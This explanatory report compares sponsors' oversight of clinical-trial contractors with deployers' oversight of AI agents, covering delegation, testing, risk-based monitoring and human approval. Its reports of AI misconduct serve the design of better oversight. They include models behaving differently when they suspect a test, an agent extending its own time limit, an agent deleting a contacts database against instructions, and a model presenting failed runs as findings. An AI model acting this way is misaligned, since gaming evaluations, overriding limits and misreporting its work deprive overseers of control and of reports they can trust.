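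Withdrawing permission early is harder than letting it expire. Prakash's scheme relies mainly on credentials that last less than an hour, which may be short enough for a web search but is a long time for an agent sending out patient data. *Agent Authenticator* would revoke a credential when an administrator orders it, when the agent fails a repeated check of its identity, or when the record of its actions has a gap.

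Chains of agents make revocation harder still. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers an agent whose own credential is still valid even though something has gone wrong with the agent or user above it. A sponsor that dismisses a CRO has a similar problem if a subcontracted laboratory can still open the trial's database. Revoking all access further down the chain is not always right, since several users may share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps a shared agent's access as long as one independent line of authorization remains valid. No standard is settled yet. *Global Token Revocation*, one of several drafts cited in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), was still work in progress in February 2026.

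### Permission without obligation

A CRO contract allows the contractor to do certain things and obliges it to do them, whereas a credential only allows them. The agent that wrongly classified a case of liver failure as expected and sent no report may have had a valid credential for sending reports. Prakash's scheme checks an agent only when it tries to do something, so a report it never tries to send triggers no check. The final block could even list the task as complete, because agents report on their own work by default.

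Ibrahim and Li's approach is closer to a contract. They start from the legal idea of delegation as a transfer of duties, which involves the person who assigns the duty, the one who must perform it and the one entitled to the performance. But they built their formal model to explain why an agent may perform a given action for a given user. We can use it to show that an agent was allowed to open a folder, but not that it should have opened the folder yesterday.

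Another approach is to attach a responsible person to each agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity scheme that binds an agent's actions to a human principal through time-limited authorization. This would help someone who was harmed find out whom to approach, but the responsible person would not learn from it what the agent was supposed to do.

Omissions also have different effects. If a CRO contract doesn't mention a duty, the sponsor keeps it. Similarly, if an agent's credential doesn't cover an action, the server refuses it. But an agent also has instructions, and when they don't cover a situation, the agent often makes the choice itself. For example, an agent that has permission to edit cases but no instructions about duplicate reports might merge two reports of liver failure from the same hospital, although they concern different patients.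 The deployer is still responsible for the mistake, but nobody at the company made the decision or knows that one was needed.

In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) explain this with a term from management theory, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without questioning them. They argue that for current AI systems, this zone includes almost any request that does not break a fixed rule. A small misunderstanding can therefore pass through many agents in a chain before anyone questions it.

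They also discuss what happens when agent A delegates to B, and B to C. A may have no agreement with C, and B may not want to identify C to A. They suggest that B monitor C and send A a signed report, while an outside body certifies B's monitoring. This is close to the British inspector's advice about subcontractors, but the inspector also expects the sponsor to know who the subcontractors are. That may be impossible for agents that meet on the open internet. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between different organizations' agents can cause failures that no single organization's controls can address.

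### An allocation table for a safety-report agent

A deployer can add the missing duties in a separate document. In the table below, the sponsor of the blood-pressure trial uses an agent to sort incoming safety reports. The sponsor runs the agent itself, so it keeps all the legal duties. The "duty-holder" is the employee who must make sure the task gets done.

*This report's own illustration, not taken from any regulator or company:*

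| Task | Agent's authority | Duty-holder | Escalation trigger | May it subdelegate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log incoming reports | Read the safety inbox and create cases, but not merge or delete them | Safety operations manager | The day's reports and new cases differ in number | Translation only, to one approved agent |
| Sort cases by urgency | Raise a case's priority, never lower it | Safety physician | The investigator marked the event as serious, or the agent finds signs that it was | No |
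| Judge the cause and whether the reaction was expected | Draft a summary | Safety physician | Every serious case | No |
| Report to regulators | Fill in a draft form, with no access to the submission system | Head of drug safety | No decision from the physician after two days | No |
| Warn investigators of new risks | Draft a letter | Head of drug safety | The physician identifies a new risk | No |
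| Check the agent's sorting | None | Quality reviewer outside the safety team | The agent missed a serious case | No |
| Anything else | None | Head of drug safety | The agent stops and asks | No |

With these rules, the report of liver failure should reach the physician even if the agent misjudges it. Ordinary software can send an alert as soon as a report marked as serious arrives. The agent has no authority to decide that the reaction was expected. If the physician is away, the head of drug safety hears about the case after two days, which leaves five of the seven days allowed for reporting a life-threatening reaction.

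An engineer could turn the columns on authority and subdelegation into a credential like Prakash's, with access to the inbox and a limit of one further delegation. The duty-holder column and most of the trigger column need job descriptions, alerts and people with time to respond. Those people cost money, so a company that bought the agent to save on staff may be tempted to leave these columns blank.

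Even with this table, if an investigator forgets to mark an event as serious and the agent misses it too, only the quality reviewer is likely to find the mistake, and perhaps not within seven days.

### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

Sorting reports is fairly predictable. If the sponsor instead asks an agent to find out why recruitment is slow at its Spanish sites, the agent might compare enrollment figures, read correspondence or email a nurse, and nobody can write down every step beforehand. Ibrahim and Li consider it infeasible to list all the operations an agent might perform.

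People who run trials also face events they could not have listed in advance. Under the US rules in the eCFR, sponsors should build contingencies into phase 2 and 3 protocols where they expect they may need to depart from the plan. For example, a protocol might allow patients who do not respond to the drug to switch early to another treatment. Phase 1 protocols, which sponsors write when they know least about the drug, can be mostly an outline, with full detail only on matters critical to safety.

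The sponsor must submit an amendment to the FDA and get the ethics committee's approval before making a significant change that the protocol doesn't provide for. If participants face an apparent immediate hazard, however, the sponsor can make a change to remove it first and notify the FDA and the committee afterwards. The agent investigating recruitment could have similar rules. It would be free to read enrollment figures but would have to ask before contacting anyone at a site. If it came across identifiable patient records, it would have to stop at once and report what it had found.

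This reply has limits. An investigator is a trained clinician who can usually recognize when a situation falls outside the protocol, whereas an agent may carry on without noticing. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to spot and question ambiguous requests, but present this as an ability engineers still need to build. An agent could also ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests.

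The exception for hazards would be dangerous to copy in full. An agent allowed to act first whenever it perceived a danger might halt treatment across the trial because it had misread one report. A safer rule would let it take only steps that are easy to reverse, such as pausing its own work. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that failures in critical, irreversible tasks should lead to termination or a human decision.

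The objection is convincing against lists of actions but much weaker against lists of duties. Section 312.50 of the US rules sets out a sponsor's general responsibilities in one sentence, including choosing qualified investigators and ensuring proper monitoring, without saying how to do either. A deployer can likewise write that patient records must stay confidential and that a named manager decides whether to contact a site, without predicting what the agent will try. Ibrahim and Li's own solution, which limits the resources an agent can reach instead of listing its actions, would reduce the damage from steps nobody foresaw.

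A sponsor can start from the duties in the regulations. Most other deployers have to write their own list, and they could easily leave out duties to people outside the company, because those people don't help draft it.

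## Checking a contractor or an agent before work begins

Before a sponsor chooses a service provider, section 3.6.7 of the ICH E6(R3) guideline makes it responsible for judging whether the provider can do the work adequately. Under section 3.6.8, the sponsor should have access to the information it needs for this, such as the provider's standard operating procedures (written instructions for routine work) and performance figures.

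### How a sponsor qualifies a CRO

Drug companies call this process "qualification". The sponsor of the blood-pressure trial might start by sending several CROs a questionnaire about their experience with similar trials, their staff turnover and their computer systems. It would then ask for their safety-reporting procedures and for figures such as the share of safety reports each firm forwarded on time last year.

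For important work, the sponsor usually sends an auditor to the most promising firm before signing. A good auditor reads the firm's procedures and also checks its past work, often by picking several old cases and following each from the day the report arrived to the day the regulator received it. If two of them went out late, the auditor asks why and what the firm has changed since. The sponsor can insist on improvements before it signs, or keep that task in-house.

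The sponsor can also look up the firm's inspection history, since the FDA publishes its warning letters and the outcomes of many inspections. A clean history is less informative than bad findings, because it may only mean that nobody has inspected the firm lately.

US rules are stricter about individuals than about firms. Under section 312.53 in the eCFR, a sponsor may select only investigators "qualified by training and experience" to study the drug, and must obtain a curriculum vitae or similar statement from each. Monitors must also have suitable training and experience. The regulations contain no matching rule for choosing the CRO, so that check depends mainly on guidance and on the sponsor's interest in getting usable data.

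A sponsor asks who will do the work, because a CRO may bring its best people to the sales meeting and later assign them to another client. Many contracts therefore name the project manager and the safety physician and require the sponsor's consent to replace either.

Under section 3.6.10, ICH accepts a provider's existing quality management, even if it is not specific to clinical trials, as long as it is fit for purpose in the trial. A courier that carries blood samples, for example, could rely on the temperature records it keeps for all its medical customers. An AI vendor could make a similar argument about its general testing if that testing is relevant to the customer's task.

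### What a deployer can learn about an agent

The easiest evidence to find is a benchmark score, a model's result on a standard set of tasks. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. A buyer can conclude that the newer model is faster and somewhat better at operating software, but a sponsor that wants safety reports sorted still doesn't know whether the model would recognize liver failure in a badly written hospital letter.

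Developers also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model's abilities and safety. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) illustrates the methods behind such tests and describes where each falls short. The company uses fixed sets of test questions, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers look for bad behavior. A system card is probably the closest equivalent of a CRO's procedures and inspection history, but the developer writes it about its own product, and it can't cover the instructions, tools and permissions that a particular deployer will add later.

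A benchmark score listed under one model's name can include another model's work. Zapier, which sells workflow automation, lists Claude Fable 5.1, from the AI company Anthropic, with a score of 31.4% on its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. Fable's safety filter blocked some steps, and another model, Opus 5, completed them. Opus 5 handled about 40% of the tasks (260 of 657), and its successes count toward the score. The score therefore describes the two models together, and a deployer whose work triggered the filter more or less often would get a different mix. The problem is similar to that of the CRO that substitutes its staff, except that Zapier disclosed the substitution.

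### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The third source of evidence is a trial on the deployer's own tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has published an unusually detailed example. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

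In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye consider this a failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for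 their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model grade its own trial.

In October the mismatch was reversed. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by three points on the index, 169 to 166, but the two did equally well on Epoch's work. A manager at Epoch could not have learned from the index in either month how the two leading models compared on the job.

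Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for such gaps. Benchmark designers often want to measure progress over earlier AI systems rather than whether a system could do a person's job. They also favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. The worst mistakes in the October round involved judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying, an error in judgment that a score for coding ability would not have revealed.

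Epoch's evidence is limited to six models at a time and a few tasks at a single organization, whose own staff set the standard. One unusually hard task can also change an average of 11 tasks a lot. General scores may still help a buyer rule out weak candidates. Models with downloadable weights were six to seven months behind the leaders on Epoch's cybersecurity index, and they struggled even with Epoch's well-defined tasks.

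Other tests also suggest that the best model depends on the work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but did badly at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar profile. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put it two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software.

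An employer can often infer one of a person's abilities from another, but the same inference is risky with AI. A statistician who can design an experiment, for example, will usually notice that a fifth of it did not run. Mollick (2026) finds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest model is often expert but still uneven, and that its weaknesses are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. A deployer should therefore test an agent on the task it will be given and approve it only for that task. Epoch has done this on a small scale. It dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

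### What thousands of test cases can show

A sponsor can test an agent on far more cases than it can check at a CRO. An auditor might follow 20 old safety reports through a CRO's files. If none was late, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true rate of late reports was below about 15%, using the standard rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of cases. The sponsor could give an agent 3,000 old reports of serious events in an afternoon. If the agent flagged every one as serious, the same rule would put its true miss rate below about one in 1,000.

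The calculation assumes that the old reports are representative of future ones. Running the agent 30 times on each of 100 reports would not be enough, because it would show how consistent the agent is on those 100 but little about how it handles others. Repetition is still worthwhile because a model can give different answers to the same input.

The sponsor can also change one detail of a test case at a time. It could give the agent the same case of liver failure with the "serious" box ticked and unticked, or written in fluent and broken English, and see whether the answer changes. This works less well with a human reviewer, who would remember the case and guess the purpose.

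Finally, the agent that does the work can be the same one that was tested. An auditor meets only some of a CRO's employees, and others may handle the trial. If the vendor lets the deployer keep using the same model version, and the deployer doesn't change the instructions or tools, every copy will be identical to the agent that passed. But every copy will also have the same faults. If a CRO reviewer consistently misreads a laboratory value, a colleague may catch the error, whereas other copies of an agent would misread the value too.

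### When the agent suspects a test

Recent models often suspect they are being tested, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, a larger test does not correct for this. Running 3,000 cases reduces the role of chance, but the results could all be off in the same direction.

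That direction is hard to predict. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, an OpenAI study, tested six models on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six succeeded less often in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. One might expect the opposite, since people behave better when observed.

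The models probably misjudged what the test was for. Hsu and Arnesen found that simply telling a model about the test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For instance, an agent that finds a folder marked off limits might decide the test is about persistence and open the folder.

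A newer model, Fable 5.2, reacted more strongly in experiments by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* describes a task that tempts a model to take an improper shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line to the instructions describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work, and peralice tried only the added line that had seemed most telling in earlier experiments. It may also fit with the OpenAI findings, because a model could infer from the line both that it is being tested and what the test is for.

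Both results mean that a deployer can't rely on a test score to predict how an agent will behave in real work. A good agent might fail because it misunderstood the test, and a careless one might pass because it recognized that it was being tested.

Sponsors have a version of this problem, because a CRO usually knows when the auditor is coming and can tidy its files and have its most experienced people in the office. But the auditor mostly reads records that the staff made months earlier, when nobody knew which cases an auditor would choose. The firm could improve those records only by falsifying dated documents. An agent that has not started work has no such records, so the deployer sees only what it does during the test.

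A deployer can get closer to the auditor's position by running the agent in parallel with its staff for a while. The agent sorts each day's real reports while employees do the job as before, and nobody acts on the agent's answers. Because the agent sees what it would see in real work, it has fewer clues that it is being tested. This works well for the safety-report agent, which has no access to the submission system anyway, but less well for an agent that books travel or moves money, because cutting it off from the real systems may reveal the test. Once the agent is in use, the deployer can compare its logged decisions with its test results, much as OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two.

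### When to check again

A CRO's past performance helps predict its future performance because most of its staff and procedures will be the same next year. Sponsors still repeat the qualification every few years, and sooner if the CRO merges with another firm, loses key people or takes on a new kind of work.

As long as an agent's version and setup stay fixed, a deployer has even better grounds for relying on its record, but an update can remove those grounds immediately. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), a comparison on a French website, dates Anthropic's release of Fable 5.1 to 1 September 2026. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. At that pace, a sponsor that requalified its agent every two years, as it might a CRO, would go through about ten versions between checks.

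Updates often improve a model, though not reliably on a given task. Between Epoch's two rounds, the average for Anthropic's Fable rose from 65% to 82%, while OpenAI's Astra stayed at 65%. Differences between the rounds may explain some of this. The Fable update also seems to have changed how the model responds to being in a test, so a deployer might need to change its testing method as well as update its results.

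For the agent that sorts safety reports, a reasonable set of triggers would be:

| Event | Comparable event at a CRO | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor introduces a new model version | A new team takes over the project | All test cases, then a period in parallel with staff |
| The vendor changes the safety filter or the substitute model | A subcontractor takes over some cases | The cases that the filter refuses or redirects |
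| The deployer changes the instructions, tools or permissions | The CRO rewrites its procedures | The cases affected, and a sample of the rest |
| Reports start arriving in a new language or about a new drug | The CRO adds a service | New cases of that kind |
| The agent misses a serious case | The CRO misses a reporting deadline | All test cases, plus variations on the one it missed |
| Three months pass without any announced change | A periodic requalification falls due | A random sample |

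The last row is there because a vendor may not announce everything. The right interval depends on how much harm a missed report could do. If the agent works inside a clinical trial, ICH's separate expectations for validating computerized systems also apply.

A deployer can follow this list only if it knows when the product has changed. It should ask the vendor for a fixed version, notice of any update, and enough time to test the new version while the old one is still running. The vendor's record of keeping such promises is worth checking before signing. Because a company's habits change more slowly than its models, that record is likely to be a better guide than the agent's record.

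The main obstacle is the effort this testing takes. A computer can check in minutes whether an agent flagged the right reports, because the sponsor already knows the answers. But people have to grade open-ended work, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks take more effort to evaluate than most benchmarks. A small firm that uses an agent for research or correspondence probably can't repeat such an exercise every ten weeks. It could stay on an older version for as long as the vendor supports it, or give the new version less freedom until that version has a record of its own.

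## Deciding how much of the work to check

For years many drug companies tried to check all of their contractors' work. During major trials, their monitors visited each site every four to eight weeks and compared the reported data with the original hospital records, a task known as source data verification. The FDA's *Oversight of Clinical Investigations* (2013) attributes this habit partly to a belief that the agency preferred it. Some government agencies and groups of cancer researchers visited sites only once every two or three years, and regulators had relied on important trials that had no regular site visits.

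The FDA instead encouraged companies to adopt risk-based monitoring, which means checking a trial in proportion to the harm that errors could do. A company that deploys an AI agent has even more reason to be selective, because the agent may take thousands of actions a day, and paying people to check every one would cancel most of the gain from using it.

### From a list of risks to a monitoring plan

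ICH sets out the procedure in sections 3.10.1 and 3.11.4 of E6(R3). Before the trial begins, the sponsor lists the data and processes that matter most to participants' safety and the reliability of the results, which ICH calls "critical to quality" factors. The FDA would normally include consent, entry criteria, drug handling, the measurements that decide the trial's outcome and the reporting of serious medical events. In the blood-pressure trial, the list would include blood-pressure readings and liver tests but not participants' heights. A few mistakes in the main measurement or a failure to report a rare reaction can change a result, while a few random mistakes in background details such as age rarely do.

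The sponsor then rates each risk by how likely it is, how easily someone would detect it and how much harm it could do. For example, nurses at a busy site are quite likely to round blood pressure to the nearest ten, but a statistician can spot this because too many readings end in zero. A pharmacist is less likely to accidentally reveal which participants are getting the real drug. But that mistake leaves little trace and could bias every later reading at the site, so it may deserve more of the monitors' time than the rounding.

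ICH prescribes no formula for combining the three ratings. Companies commonly score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores, which can hide a serious risk. A trivial error that happens constantly and is easy to spot (5 × 1 × 1) gets the same score as an equally visible error that almost never happens but could kill someone (1 × 1 × 5). In 2013 the FDA told sponsors to concentrate on risks that were both important and likely. Its *A Risk-Based Approach to Monitoring of Clinical Investigations Questions and Answers* (2023) clarified that sponsors should also monitor unlikely risks that could do serious harm, as well as new risks that appear during the trial.

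A sponsor can sometimes remove a risk instead of monitoring it, for example by giving every site a device that records blood pressure automatically. For risks that remain, it can set acceptable ranges in advance, such as no more than 5% of participants missing the final reading. If 7% miss it, the sponsor has to check for a common cause, such as an inconvenient appointment schedule, and decide whether to act. ICH also expects the sponsor to describe important breaches of these ranges, and how it responded, in the trial's final report.

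The sponsor writes a monitoring plan that sets out who will check what, by which method and why. The FDA recommends including a sampling plan, the reason for thinking the sample represents the rest, and a list of problems that monitors must escalate immediately. In the blood-pressure trial, monitors might confirm that every participant consented but compare full records for only one in five.

The monitoring plan changes as the trial goes on. ICH allows monitors to check a sample of the data and expects a larger sample if earlier checks found poor data. The FDA suggests monitoring closely at first when a trial is complex or its investigators are inexperienced, then less once the procedures are working. When monitors find an important problem at one site, the sponsor should check whether other sites have it too.

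### Experiments with less checking

Checking less saves money but may let more serious mistakes through. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment called ADAMON that tested this. It covered 11 academic trials of treatments ranging from cancer drugs to surgery. The researchers randomly assigned the trials' 213 sites to extensive monitoring (104 sites) or risk-adapted monitoring (109 sites). They assigned whole sites because a monitor who finds a mistake often retrains the staff, which affects every patient there.

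The researchers first sorted trials into three risk classes based on how dangerous the treatment was compared with ordinary care, whether there were other warning signs, and how simple and robust the trial's procedures were. They left out high-risk trials, which would have had almost full monitoring under either approach. Of the 11 trials they studied, eight were intermediate-risk and three were low-risk.

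Under extensive monitoring, monitors verified all the data for every patient. Under risk-adapted monitoring, they first visited an intermediate-risk site after it had enrolled one or two patients and judged whether it had noticeable problems. If it did, they generally returned at least three times a year and checked key data for at least half the patients. If not, they returned about once a year and checked key data for at least a fifth. They still confirmed every patient's consent, and they verified all of one patient's records to look for systematic errors. A low-risk site normally got one visit.

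Independent auditors then examined the files of 1,618 patients at 156 sites without knowing which kind of monitoring each site had received. They looked for major violations in consent, patient selection, treatment, outcome measurement and the reporting of serious medical events. They found one or more such violations for 64.2% of patients at the extensively monitored sites and 59.2% at the others.

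These percentages mix very different trials, so the main analysis compared sites within each trial. It estimated the difference in the log odds of a violation, where a positive number means more violations under risk-adapted monitoring. The estimate was −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.33. The whole interval lay below 0.60, the limit the researchers had set in advance for accepting risk-adapted monitoring as no worse. At best, extensive monitoring might have reduced the share of patients with a major violation by 8.2 percentage points.

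Extensive monitoring required 2.1 times as many visits and 2.7 times as much time on site for that small possible benefit. In the low-risk trials, it took 5.2 times as much time. These figures measure effort rather than money, but monitors' time is a large part of the expense.

ADAMON doesn't settle the question for high-risk trials, and all the sites knew that auditors were coming, which may have made both groups more careful. Even so, auditors found violations in 18% to 99% of patients, depending on the trial, while the researchers had expected 5% to 10%. Brosteanu and colleagues partly blamed protocols that were ambiguous, needlessly complicated or at odds with local practice. In 227 cases, for instance, staff ignored a rule about when to change the treatment. Neither kind of monitoring seemed to prevent violations, and sites showed no consistent improvement with later patients. Checking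 afterwards also couldn't correct most violations, since staff can't go back and take a blood sample they missed.

One result favors extensive monitoring. Auditors found 290 serious medical events that sites had reported late or not at all. Under extensive monitoring, 18% of these (23 of 128) had never reached the sponsor, compared with 31% (50 of 162) under risk-adapted monitoring. Extensive monitoring seems to have led sites to report some events late rather than never. These raw counts aren't adjusted for differences between trials, but failing to report a case of liver failure is a serious error. It would be sensible to look for unreported serious events in every patient's records, even in a trial that checks only a sample of nearly everything else.

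*New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research, supports the main result. It combined two large studies and found, with moderate confidence, that the risk of a major or critical problem was almost the same under risk-based and extensive monitoring. The risk ratio was 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.33, so risk-based monitoring could still mean up to a third more problems or a fifth fewer. ADAMON, the first such experiment published in full, is presumably one of the two studies, so the review is only partly independent support. The review gives two figures for the extra resources extensive monitoring requires, three to five times and up to 3.4 times.

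The review also includes a study of annual site visits at sites that already had central and local checks. Major or critical problems were found in 6.4% of participants with the visits and 3.8% without them. The visits cost about $2 million, and none of the problems missed without them seriously affected safety or the results. A sponsor might still want the visits, but it could probably put the money to better use.

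### When a funder asked for full checks afterwards

The I-SPY COVID trial tested 11 drug treatments in 1,111 patients with severe COVID-19 while monitors could not enter hospitals. The organizers replaced source data verification with a short checklist that staff completed for each patient every day. Some hospitals sent laboratory results and medication records electronically. A group that included critical-care doctors also met weekly to review deaths and other serious events.

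After all the treatment groups in a trial had closed, a US government funder asked for traditional checks of the data against hospital records. Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*, report that monitors checked 340,532 data fields from 333 patients and changed 1,234 of them, or 0.36%. The corrections moved nine patients' recovery dates by a median of two days, and monitors found two adverse events missing from the trial database. No conclusion about any drug changed. The work took about 61,000 hours and cost $6.1 million, or about $4,900 for each corrected field.

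This is good evidence that routine verification can be a poor use of money, but a weaker argument for simply dropping it. The organizers had put several other controls in its place. Sites and monitors chose which patients to check, so the unchecked records may have been worse. The trial's sponsor, which has an interest in cheaper monitoring, employs at least one of the authors. Ten of the 11 treatments had already failed to show the large benefit the trial was designed to detect, and small corrections were unlikely to reverse such a clear result.

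The most useful lesson may be to prevent errors. At hospitals that began transferring records electronically, the share of wrong fields fell from 0.37% to 0.29%. Abbasi and colleagues expect a larger effect if hospitals can send more of their data this way. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to have ordinary software copy a patient's number between systems, so that the agent can't mistype it.

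### What a sample can find

Risk-based monitoring relies on sampling, which finds common errors quickly and rare ones very slowly. Suppose each action has a probability p of being wrong and someone checks n actions chosen at random. The probability that one action is right is 1 − p, and the probability that all n are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

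| How often the agent errs | Chance that 300 checks find an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | about 300,000 |

The figures in the table are correct only if the checker recognizes every error. If the checker notices only half of them, the chance of finding a 1-in-100 error in 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

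Checking a sample can also reveal a problem without finding every error. An agent that takes 100,000 actions a month and gets 1% wrong makes about 1,000 mistakes, and a sample of 300 actions would contain about three of them. Those three are enough to alert the deployer, but the other 997 remain uncorrected until somebody looks for them. That may be acceptable for misfiled emails but not for deleted records.

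*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells a case that Fortune reported. An investor was using Replit's coding agent to build software on top of a database of contacts, and had written the most important restrictions in capital letters. The agent worked well enough for eight days, then deleted 1,206 executives' records on the ninth. Reviewing a sample of the first eight days' work would probably have revealed some ordinary mistakes, but it could not have revealed a deletion that had not happened yet.

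Rare actions that could cause severe harm need approval beforehand. This is practical when the deployer can identify them by type. If only 20 of an agent's 100,000 monthly actions are deletions, a person can review all 20, whereas a random sample of 300 actions would most likely include none. Approval is much less helpful when a dangerous mistake looks like routine work. Wrongly classifying a case of liver failure as expected would not trigger an approval request, so the agent also needs the automatic alert for reports marked as serious.

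### Sorting an agent's actions by harm

A deployer can use the sponsor's procedure with one change. Whether someone can undo an action matters more for an agent, because it can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anybody looks. Suppose the sponsor of the blood-pressure trial has an agent that handles correspondence and payments with the sites. The limits below are illustrative, and a real company would set its own:

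| Action | Can someone undo it? | Possible harm | Check | What pauses the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File emails and draft internal summaries | Yes | Small | A person reviews 300 random items a month | Eight or more errors in the sample |
| Update a site's contact details | Yes, if someone notices | Serious, because a safety warning could go to the wrong address | Software asks the site to confirm every change | Two changes that sites reject in one week |
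| Pay routine invoices under $1,000 | With difficulty | Moderate | Software compares each invoice with the contract, and a person reviews one in ten | A duplicate payment, or more than $10,000 in a day |
| Delete records or send patient data outside the company | Often not | Serious | A named person approves each action beforehand | Any attempt without approval |

The limit of eight errors works like a sponsor's acceptable range. If the deployer can tolerate a 1% error rate, it should expect about three errors in a monthly sample of 300 items. At that rate, chance alone would produce eight or more in only about 1% of months, so the agent would rarely be paused without good reason. If the true error rate rose to 4%, the sample would contain eight or more errors about nine times in ten. A limit of four would catch a rise in errors sooner, but it would also pause an agent with a 1% error rate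 in about a third of months.

The agent must not be able to change the limit. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes "The AI Scientist", a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments exceeded a time limit during testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A payment limit that exists only in the agent's instructions has the same weakness, so the bank or the payment software should enforce the limit.

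The deployer should also follow the sponsor's practice of checking more at the start. It might review half the routine invoices in the first month, one in ten once the agent has a good record, and half again when the vendor updates the model. ADAMON also suggests that if reviewers keep finding the same mistake, the deployer should look at the instructions before adding more reviewers. The FDA likewise warns that a badly designed protocol can make a trial unreliable even if the monitoring is rigorous. A deployer can correct an agent's instructions more quickly than a sponsor can retrain the staff of 200 hospitals.

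### When approval becomes a habit

If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and deciding carefully whether to approve each one takes three minutes, reviewing them all would take 50 hours of work a day. If 2% of those actions could do lasting harm, reviewing only those would take one hour.

Passi and Singh, who observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, argue that a person can supervise an agent only if that person understands what it can do and how it fails, sees enough of its work, and can control it. Otherwise the person intervenes too late or not at all. For example, a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell that the agent has started using the wrong data.

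They also argue that a reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because someone who has approved 500 sensible requests in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. Fieldwork like theirs can show how supervision fails, but it can't establish how often approvers across many companies miss a dangerous request. A deployer needs to know how often its own staff miss them before it relies on their approvals.

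The deployer can measure how often staff approve requests they ought to refuse by mixing in a few test requests of that kind, with the real action blocked, and counting the approvals. Drug companies check their monitors in a similar way. The FDA describes visits on which a supervisor or another evaluator accompanies a monitor to check that the monitor does the job properly. If approvers let half the test requests through, the deployer should send them fewer requests, give them more information or take the dangerous permission away from the agent.

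Passi and Singh warn that without enough time, authority and expertise, the person in charge becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures without the means to prevent them. The safety physician in the blood-pressure trial can reasonably be held responsible for approving a summary of a liver failure if the original hospital letter is attached and there is time to read it. But if the physician must approve 300 summaries in a morning without the letters, the signature protects the company more than the participants.

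Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, rejects the usual argument for human oversight. When AI advises people on decisions, they tend to mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they disregard the advice when it would help most. Himmelreich argues that people who recognize this weakness should commit in advance to following the AI.

This objection applies mainly to difficult judgments. A physician who overrules a good agent about whether a drug caused a reaction could make the safety reports less accurate, so a deployer should compare the physician's record with the agent's before deciding which of them makes the final decision. The objection is weaker for irreversible actions. The person who approves a deletion usually needs only to know a fact, such as whether there is a backup, and doesn't need better judgment than the agent. An agent may also act before anyone has checked its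 work, whereas advice does no harm until somebody acts on it.

### Judging an agent by its uncorrected work

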